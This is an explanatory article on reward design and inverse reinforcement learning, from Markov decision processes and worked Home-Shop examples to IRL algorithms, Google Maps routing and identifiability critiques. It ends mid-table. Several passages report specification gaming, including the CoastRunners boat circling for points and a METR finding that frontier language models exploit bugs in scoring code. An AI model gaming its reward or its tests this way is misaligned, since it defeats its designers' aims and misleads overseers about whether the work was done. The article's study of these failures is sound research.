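# Reward functions that are inferred or emerge instead of being written by hand: inverse reinforcement learning and its difficulties

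## Reward functions and the trouble with writing them by hand

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action a machine can take in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, describes programs trained this way that have beaten the best human players at Go and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors. A programmer usually writes the reward function as a formula, but writing one that captures what people want has proved hard, even for experts and even for simple games. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses observed behaviour and knowledge of the environment to infer a reward function that would account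 for the behaviour. IRL has its own difficulties, and some researchers would rather let the reward arise from the environment or do without one.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The usual description of the reinforcement learning problem comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent, which learns and chooses, and an environment, which covers everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The textbook counts the calculation of the reward as part of the environment even when it happens inside the body of a robot or an animal, because the reward defines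 the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's control.

One of the book's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its states are two battery levels, high and low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to its charger. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery sometimes works and sometimes strands the robot. The dynamics are the probabilities of these outcomes, where P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. These probabilities fully describe how the environment behaves only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, a condition called the Markov property.

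A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. Comparing policies means adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and the usual method scales down the later ones. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. An agent that receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has a total, the return, of

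r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the agent runs forever.

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. Values obey a simple recursion, the Bellman equation:

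value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. Solving an MDP means finding a policy whose value is as high as possible in every state.

### A world with two places

A very small MDP illustrates all of this, and later sections return to it. It has two states, Home and Shop, and two actions, Stay and Move. Stay always leaves the agent where it is, and Move always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward is 1 when the agent chooses Stay in Shop and 0 otherwise. By stipulation, this is the true reward, meaning that it captures what the designer wants.

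Suppose the agent goes to the Shop and stays there. It collects 1 at every step in the Shop, so the Bellman equation is V(Shop) = 1 + 0.9 × V(Shop), whose only solution is V(Shop) = 10. Moving from Home to the Shop takes one step and earns nothing, so V(Home) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The world is small enough to list every policy that picks one fixed action in each place.

| Policy | Value of Home | Value of Shop |
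|---|---|---|
| Go to the Shop and stay there | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in whichever place it starts | 0 | 10 |
| Go Home and stay there | 0 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 0 |

Mixing the policies does not help either. An agent that idles at Home for one step before leaving gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 9. One that steps out of the Shop and comes straight back also gets 8.1, instead of 10. Regret is the true reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. An agent that starts at Home and never leaves has a regret of 9.

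The same world shows how a well-meant addition can spoil a reward function. If the designer fears the agent will take too long to discover the Shop, they might add a bonus for each arrival there. With a bonus of 2, going to the Shop and staying is worth 2 + 9 = 11 from Home. Walking back and forth forever, which collects the bonus on every other step, is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, so the agent still settles in the Shop. With a bonus of 3, the two figures become 12 and about 15.8. The best policy under the written reward is now to shuttle between the two places without staying in either, which earns a true reward of zero. The best policy changes at a bonus of about 2.1, a threshold nobody would notice just by reading the formula.

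### Written rewards that failed

The vacuum robot in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook is a well-known example similar to the shuttling agent. Russell and Norvig (1995) warned in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it. In the version people usually retell, from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in a later edition, the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter suggests giving one point for each clean square at each time step instead, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. As a general rule, designers should measure what they want to see in the environment rather than how the agent ought to behave. Sutton and Barto give the same advice for chess, where only winning should earn a reward,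 since an agent that earned points for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game.

This is good advice, but it is not always easy to follow. According to the 1995 footnote, weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. Even when cleanliness can be measured, a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically between long breaks can reach the same average cleanliness, and the designer still has to decide which is preferable.

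OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was actually trained, unlike the vacuum robot, which is a thought experiment. Researchers trained the agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

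Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat example that studying the formula alone is not enough, and the arithmetic of the Shop supports this. If the game's makers had laid out the targets a little differently, or left out the lagoon, the agent would probably not have gone in circles. Whether a reward function is good depends on the dynamics of the environment in which the agent collects the reward.

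An agent rewarded only for the outcome its designers want will often learn nothing. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but learning agents win so rarely that a reward for winning gives them no signal to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which counts monsters, gold and depth. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monsters there. In a StarCraft II benchmark that rewarded damage to enemy units, some of those units had shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues argue that designers often cannot avoid such proxies, because either agents achieve the real aim too rarely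 to learn from it or the aim, like an appropriately polite tone in conversation, is too difficult to write down precisely.

In practice, designers write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does and revise the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found this trial-and-error method widespread in research on self-driving cars. It also applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for driving and found flaws throughout.

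Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward functions, and theirs typically produce higher benchmark scores than those of human experts. But people usually wrote the benchmark's own scoring by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several methods in which a language model drafts reward code and revises it using feedback on the resulting policies. One test bed, HumanoidBench, is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot and comes with ready-made rewards for walking and crawling. The walking reward multiplies together terms for an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second and small control effort, which seems a fair description of walking. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75 percent on the ready-made rewards, but the robots flailed, and human raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

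Only two people rated the policies, and both had co-written the study, but 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on this benchmark were the lowest possible. A more serious worry is that the policies had trained on rewards written by a language model, so their odd behaviour does not show whether the ready-made formulas are at fault. The researchers therefore scripted two policies themselves, one that hops along facing backward and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the ready-made reward as the learned policies did. So the formulas give high rewards to behaviour that nobody would call walking or crawling, though the scripts cannot show how often an agent trained on the formulas would learn such behaviour. In another test bed, a simulated robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. The ready-made reward included terms for contact force, but a policy that scored well on it still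 pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Language models also learn partly from rewards, and similar problems arise. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, which the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The signal gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors, and the habit then spread to conversations where that personality was switched off. More worryingly, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that some leading models exploit bugs in a task's scoring code instead of solving the task.

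### Ways round the formula

In all these cases, the agent learned from a reward that differed from the designer's objective, meaning whatever the designer scores the agent by in the end. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this without writing a better formula. The most direct is to infer the reward function from human demonstrations, as IRL does. People can often do a task that they cannot specify, and OpenAI observed that an agent that had learned from human players would have tried to finish the boat race, since nearly all of them do. In a related proposal, the machine learns the reward together with people and remains uncertain about it while it acts. Similarly, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a written reward function as only evidence of what its designer meant. Other proposals derive rewards from the environment instead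 of human judgement. Hunger and pain steer animals although nobody wrote them down, and a machine's rewards might likewise come from selection or from the measured consequences of its actions. Finally, some critics think that a reward function is the wrong target altogether. They dispute what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number.

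## The view that rewards should be inferred from behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought IRL into machine learning with a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to the discussion forum LessWrong, one of his reasons was that an observer can't look up the reward function of a human or animal and so has to reconstruct it. Another was that a machine learning a task from a teacher could first infer the teacher's reward function, then use it to learn the task. Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

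### Why infer a reward and not just copy

The obvious way to learn from a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour is on record, is to copy them. Behavioural cloning does this by treating each recorded situation as a training example and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. It produces a policy without a reward function, so supporters of IRL need a reason to infer a reward function first. Abbeel and Ng gave the best-known reason in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where they wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

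The reward function for chess is succinct, giving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while a policy has to specify a move for every position that can arise. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with the argument about transfer, which is that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movements, is likely to spoil a learned policy, while the reward function remains a useful basis for a new one.

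The same is true in the world of Home and Shop, where the best policy is a table with two entries, Move at Home and Stay in Shop. Suppose the direct road closes and every trip now goes through a Park. The table has no entry for the Park, but the reward function, 1 for staying in the Shop and 0 otherwise, still applies. An agent that knows the new map can use it to calculate that moving on is worth 9 in the Park and 8.1 at Home.

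When a program learns by copying, its mistakes can also compound. A program that drifts slightly off the demonstrator's path reaches situations for which it has no examples, makes worse mistakes there and drifts further. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) notes that the regret of behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. An expert can fix this by correcting the program as it acts, but has to be available during training.

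Abbeel and Ng's other argument is that rewards are hard to write by hand, and their example is driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, the distance to the kerb and to pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify those weights. It may be easy to say in plain English what a driver maximises, presumably something like personal happiness, but the reward for a learning program has to be a formula over the positions and speeds of cars.

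This argument is weaker where the reward is already measured. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle, a question few cyclists could answer. He finds learning from behaviour less obviously sensible in finance, where the costs and rewards are real amounts.

### Older versions in control theory and economics

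Barnes and colleagues trace Russell's question back to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who asked in 1964 when a given rule for controlling a linear system is optimal for some cost function. Control theorists call this problem inverse optimal control. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Since the 1980s they have also done this for sequences of choices with delayed consequences, using dynamic discrete choice models. These models are Markov decision processes, as in IRL.

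John Rust, who developed much of this work, compares the two fields in a survey with Pranjal Rawat, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One of their examples is the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past behaviour cannot show what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish consumers want from cars, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. As with the closed road to the Shop, the reasoning is that preferences stay the same after a change that makes past behaviour useless as a guide.

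### A condition for optimality and a linear program

Ng and Russell's simplest case assumes that the observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's entire policy, and that this policy is optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so the unknown R is a list with one number per state. The symbol a₁ denotes whichever action the demonstrator takes in a given state. P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under a₁, and Pₐ is the same matrix for an alternative action a.

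Because the reward in a state is the same whatever the agent does there, the best action is the one that leads, on average, to the most valuable next state. The demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state and for every alternative, where V lists the values of the states under that policy. The Bellman equation gives V = R + γP₁V, and solving it gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Putting this into the inequality yields Ng and Russell's condition:

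(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a₁

In the two-place world, suppose the agent receives a reward of *s* for each step in the Shop and *h* for each step at Home, whatever it does there. An agent that goes to the Shop and stays has V(Shop) = 10*s* and V(Home) = *h* + 9*s*. The condition requires V(Shop) ≥ V(Home), which simplifies to *s* ≥ *h*. The pairs (*s*, *h*) = (1, 0), (7, 2) and (−3, −100) all satisfy it.

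Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because all policies then earn the same reward. Russell had already recognised in 1998 that even perfect information about the best behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

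Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the candidates, and they chose the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin. For each state, the program computes how much higher the value of the next state is under the demonstrator's action than under the next best one. It adds up these margins and subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It then maximises the result over all rewards that satisfy the condition and stay below a fixed size. The problem is linear in R, so standard software solves it quickly. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows the estimated reward becoming simpler as λ rises.

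Ng and Russell acknowledged that the margins are a heuristic, which may not recover the true rewards, as the two-place world shows. The margin there is *s* − *h* in both states. If rewards may not exceed 1 in size and λ is below 2, the program returns 1 for the Shop and −1 for Home. Above 2, it returns zero for both. If the true rewards are 1 and 0, no value of λ makes them the only solution, although the rewards returned for λ below 2 still lead an agent to the Shop.

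In practice, observers seldom know the whole policy, so Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from a finite set of recorded trajectories. Observers may also have to estimate the dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio analysed a related method for problems with *n* states and *k* actions. They proved that on the order of *n*² log(*nk*) samples are enough for it to return a reward that produces the observed policy, provided that some reward makes this policy strictly better than all others.

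### Matching what the demonstrator does

Abbeel and Ng aimed only for a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own unknown reward, whether or not the algorithm recovers that reward. They describe each state by a list of features φ(*s*), such as whether a car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(*s*), with unknown weights w.

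The feature expectations of a policy, μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. In the two-place world, with one feature for being at Home and one for being in the Shop, an agent that starts at Home, goes to the Shop and stays there has feature expectations of 1 and 9. One that never leaves Home has 10 and 0. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is w·μ, and two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for every possible w.

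The algorithm is a loop:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the recorded trajectories.
2. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, of total length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

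Suppose the demonstrator walks to the Shop and stays, and the loop starts with the policy of never leaving Home. The feature expectations differ by −9 for Home and 9 for the Shop, so step 3 yields weights of about −0.71 and 0.71. The best policy for these weights is to walk to the Shop and stay. This matches the demonstrator exactly, so the loop ends. The weights differ from the true ones, 0 and 1, but the policy earns the same true reward as the demonstrator.

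The general guarantee holds because the gap in true reward between demonstrator and learner equals the true weights times the difference in their feature expectations. If the true weights have length at most 1 and the difference has length at most ε, the gap cannot exceed ε. If no single policy in the collection comes that close, the learner can mix several by choosing one at random, with set probabilities, once at the start, or a person can pick one from the collection. If the features leave out part of what the demonstrator cares about, performance suffers roughly in proportion to what is missing.

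Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations suffice, but their bound is very conservative. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95 percent confidence, and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where the best possible value is 10, it comes to about 19,000 trajectories. In their experiments on a 128-by-128 grid, where a few unknown regions carried rewards, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while simple copying needed many times more.

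Their other test was a simulated highway on which the player's car was faster than all the others. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a careful style, one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and one that kept to the middle lane and ignored everyone else. The learned policies drove in recognisably the same styles. The algorithm gave collisions a negative weight for the careful style and a large positive weight for the aggressive one. The middle-lane driver crashed about as often as some of the deliberately nasty ones, but the algorithm put almost all the weight on the lanes, with 0.81 for the middle lane and 0.01 for collisions, which seems right for a driver who does not care about crashing either way. The demonstration is encouraging, but it is weak as a measurement because the theory gives no guarantees about the weights and the authors chose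 each policy by inspection from 30 iterations.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Feature matching does not determine a unique policy, because many policies can have the same feature expectations. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, only a mixture of policies will match, and many mixtures can. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved this ambiguity with a principle from statistical physics. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, it uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the features.

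When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form:

P(trajectory) = e^(reward of the trajectory) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponentials over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. If three routes have rewards of −10, −11 and −13, a driver takes them with probabilities of about 71, 26 and 4 percent. The model gives occasional detours some probability, whereas a method that assumed strict optimality would have to find a reward that makes the detour optimal. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that works if the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

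To fit the weights, the method makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The direction in which to adjust them, the gradient, turns out to be

observed feature counts − expected feature counts

where the second term is what the model predicts under the current weights. If drivers make two left turns on an average trip and the model predicts three, the cost of a left turn has to go up. At the optimum the two counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over. Listing all possible routes would take forever in a real city, but the expected counts do not require it. A backward pass from the destination gives the probability of each turn at each junction, and a forward pass from the origin then gives how often the driver will use each road.

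Ziebart and colleagues tested this on the routes of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, using twelve weeks of GPS data that covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features, based on the miles on each type of road and the number of each kind of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, noisy or circular, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. They gave each model the origin and destination of a trip and had it predict the route.

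| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning is a successor to Ng and Russell's approach, and Bayesian IRL uses the action-based model. The maximum-entropy model does best on both measures, but it beats the action-based model by much less than either beats the assumption that taxi drivers take the fastest route. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights, and nearly half of the trips still departed from the prediction by more than a tenth of their distance.

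### A probability for every reward

The methods so far return one reward function, or one policy. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for each candidate. It starts with a prior, P(R), and updates it with every observed action:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(first action | R) × P(second action | R) × …

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function leads to behaviour. In the model Ziebart and colleagues describe, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Someone who behaves this way is usually called Boltzmann-rational. They make mistakes, but the more return a mistake would lose, the less likely they are to make it.

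Suppose three candidate rewards for the two-place world are equally likely at first. One gives 1 for staying in the Shop, another gives 1 for staying at Home, and the third is always zero. The demonstrator then moves from Home to the Shop and stays there for a step. Under the Shop reward, moving has a value of 9 and staying at Home 8.1, so the move has a probability of 71 percent. The same calculation gives 87 percent for staying in the Shop, and 62 percent for both actions together. Both actions together have a probability of 4 percent under the Home reward and 25 percent under the zero reward, since the demonstrator then chooses between staying and moving at random. After this one trip, the probabilities of the Shop, Home and zero rewards are about 68, 4 and 28 percent. After five such trips, the probability of the zero reward is about 1 percent.

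The zero reward, which Ng and Russell had to exclude by a heuristic, therefore becomes less probable given the evidence. This approach takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward requires solving the decision problem again, and there are usually far too many candidates to try them all. Ramachandran and Amir drew random samples from the distribution. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim later searched only for its peak, which takes less computation but does not provide the probabilities.

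Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL look similar but can infer different rewards from the same data. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third. Bayesian IRL's Boltzmann-rational driver instead chooses at each junction, and so takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The position of a city's junctions therefore affects what Bayesian IRL infers about drivers' preferences.

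### Two players and a neural network

Barnes and colleagues show that the classic algorithms are all versions of one game with two players. One player picks a reward function that makes the demonstrator look as much better than the learner as possible. The other picks a policy that makes this gap as small as possible:

min over policies, max over rewards: (demonstrator's return) − (learner's return)

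Abbeel and Ng's loop alternates full moves in this game, choosing a reward in step 3 and a policy in step 5. The adversarial methods that appeared from 2016 onwards use a neural network for each player and train the two together. The reward network is a discriminator that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, while the policy network learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. These methods don't need hand-picked features or a solution to the whole decision problem at every step, which made IRL practical for robots with continuous movements. But the training can be unstable, and some of these methods mainly aim to reproduce the demonstrator's policy, which gives up part of the original reason for inferring a reward.

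### Routes for Google Maps

According to Rawat and Rust's survey of August 2026, the largest published application of IRL is still the one at Google, where Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences. They used 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network with 200 million states. They divided the world into regions, each with its own reward function, and trained for the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

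The baseline was a traditional cost function, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the estimated travel time. Its best route matched the traveller's actual route exactly in 42.8 percent of car trips worldwide. The inferred reward raised this to 49.6 percent, a relative improvement of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, the share rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent.

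Most of this gain came from using a larger reward function. In the same nine cities, with a simple weighted sum of road features, the Bayesian, maximum-entropy and Google algorithms matched between 45 and 46 percent of car trips. With a neural network and a separate number for every road segment, a total of 360 million parameters, they matched about 50 percent. The Google algorithm beat the next best by less than half a percent. It models a traveller who considers all routes over the next ten or so steps and assumes the best route beyond that. It trained 70 percent faster than the maximum-entropy method.

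A reward function with 360 million parameters is not a succinct description of what drivers want. Some of those parameters make useful corrections to the map but don't represent anyone's preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the old cost function sent people on a long, narrow detour. Enough drivers used the road anyway that the inferred reward corrected the mistake.

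Even so, the reward was far more compact than a policy would have been. The best action at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy needs an entry for every pair of junction and destination, while the reward needs only one number per turn or road segment. Google could compute these numbers once, store them and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request. This illustrates Abbeel and Ng's argument, with the destination as the part of the environment that changes.

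The accuracy figures do not show that travellers were happier with their routes. The trips came from people using Google's navigation, so some of their choices presumably reflect its existing suggestions. Barnes and colleagues also concede that the system will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what users want, although they tried to filter out poor routes.

### The merger with econometrics

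Computer scientists and economists worked on the same problem for decades with little contact, and Rawat and Rust show that they arrived at the same equations. In both fields the probability of an action is

P(action | state) = e^(Q/σ) / (sum of e^(Q/σ) over all actions)

where Q is the value of the action and σ measures how much choices vary. The explanations differ. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them, but they see things that the researcher does not. A driver who leaves the fastest road may be stopping at a bakery. The choice looks random only from outside. In IRL, the randomness belongs to the policy itself, and the mathematics rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Rust and Rawat see no obvious reason why a person would care about that. For drivers in particular, *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) derived maximum-entropy IRL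 as a special case of the economists' account.

Because the equations are shared, researchers in each field can use the other's methods. Most IRL algorithms are slow because they have to solve a complete decision problem for each reward they try. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by estimating the choice probabilities first and working backwards from them. The first step is ordinary classification, predicting which action a person will take in each state. The second is solving a set of linear equations, which becomes a regression problem when there are too many states to list. Rawat and Rust see promise in methods that combine this two-step approach with learning from recorded experience, without a model of the dynamics. They credit both Hotz and Miller and Kang and colleagues (2025) with showing that the two-step approach can recover the reward exactly.

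The two-place world is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that a person at Home moves 66.5 percent of the time and a person in the Shop stays 84.4 percent of the time, and that σ is 1. One more assumption is necessary: in each state, the researcher has to know the reward of one action. Here, let moving pay nothing. The formula for the choice probabilities implies that the value of a state equals the value of moving minus the logarithm of the probability of moving, so

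V(Home) = 0.9 × V(Shop) − ln 0.665

V(Shop) = 0.9 × V(Home) − ln 0.156

The solution gives values of about 10.9 for Home and 11.7 for the Shop. Both are higher than the earlier values of 9 and 10 because in this model varied choices have value in themselves. Working back through the Bellman equation then recovers the true reward, which is 1 for staying in the Shop and 0 for staying at Home, without guessing a reward and solving for the resulting behaviour.

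Newer estimators extend this to problems with neural-network rewards. Oğuz and Bray (2026), whom Rawat and Rust cite, rewrite the Bellman equation to avoid the repeated solving and report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

Both the speed and the answer depend on the assumption about the known action. If the reward for leaving Home is −1, the same percentages imply a reward of 0.53 for staying in the Shop and −0.53 for staying at Home. Both reward functions fit the records perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one cannot be detected from the data and can still lead to wrong predictions once the environment changes.

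## The view that behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

The usual behavioural models in IRL assume that people choose optimally or make random mistakes, but real people also make systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects to need two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that treats mistakes as random cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the program instead assumes that the student overvalues the near future, it might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and a machine acting on this could delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

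Some researchers conclude more generally that no amount of behaviour can show what a person wants without assumptions about the mistakes that person makes.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, made this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find some reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. Christiano called this problem easy because it leaves out the usual practical obstacles, but he considered it still far from solved.

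Researchers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts behaviour. But a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would do. To do better, the machine has to distinguish the person's mistakes from the rest of their behaviour, and predictive accuracy doesn't measure how well it does that.

Suppose a person in the world of Home and Shop always stays where she is, whether at Home or in the Shop. She may choose well and like both places equally, with a reward of 1 for each step she stays in either. Staying at Home is then worth 10 to her and moving only 9. Or she may value only the Shop but never look beyond the next reward. Neither action at Home gives an immediate reward, so she stays there. Both explanations predict everything she does. Under the first, a helper should leave her where she is, but under the second, taking her from Home to the Shop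 would gain her 9.

Christiano thought that the error models of the time, which mostly added random noise to good choices, were far too simple. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he suspected it would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. He expected a model of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science might one day supply one, but he thought it more likely to show that the question of what the brain is optimising was badly defined.

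He conceded, however, that inferring goals works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example was driving from one point to another, so the later success of Google's route planner is consistent with his view. He doubted that the approach would extend to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where decisions have wide consequences and a machine would be most useful if it decided better than the experts.

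### Behaviour as a planner plus a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases, so that *p*(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The machine has to infer both *p* and R from π. They assume that it already knows π and the environment's dynamics perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

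For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward it receives. Without assumptions about the planner, observed behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The ambiguity is milder for perfectly rational agents, because observing them in more environments can reduce it.

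To show what this could cost, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy π that the machine might follow,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

In the two-place world with rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. Whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it a regret of at least 10. If it makes one fixed choice in each place, its regret can reach 20, under a reward function that gives −1 for those two choices and 1 for the others. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the machine cannot rule out that reward function.

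The paper's more surprising claim is that a preference for simplicity does not help here. It does help in most of science, where any data fit countless theories and scientists get by because they prefer simple ones. The worst case alone may not seem very alarming, since nobody believes in a planner that ignores its reward.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They construct three degenerate explanations that fit any policy. The table shows these for a person who moves when at Home and stays when in the Shop, along with the sensible explanation of her behaviour and its exact negative.

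| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a machine does if it maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Seeks the highest return | 1 for staying in the Shop | Goes to the Shop and stays |
| Indifferent | Always moves at Home and stays in the Shop | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving at Home, 1 for staying in the Shop | Copies the person |
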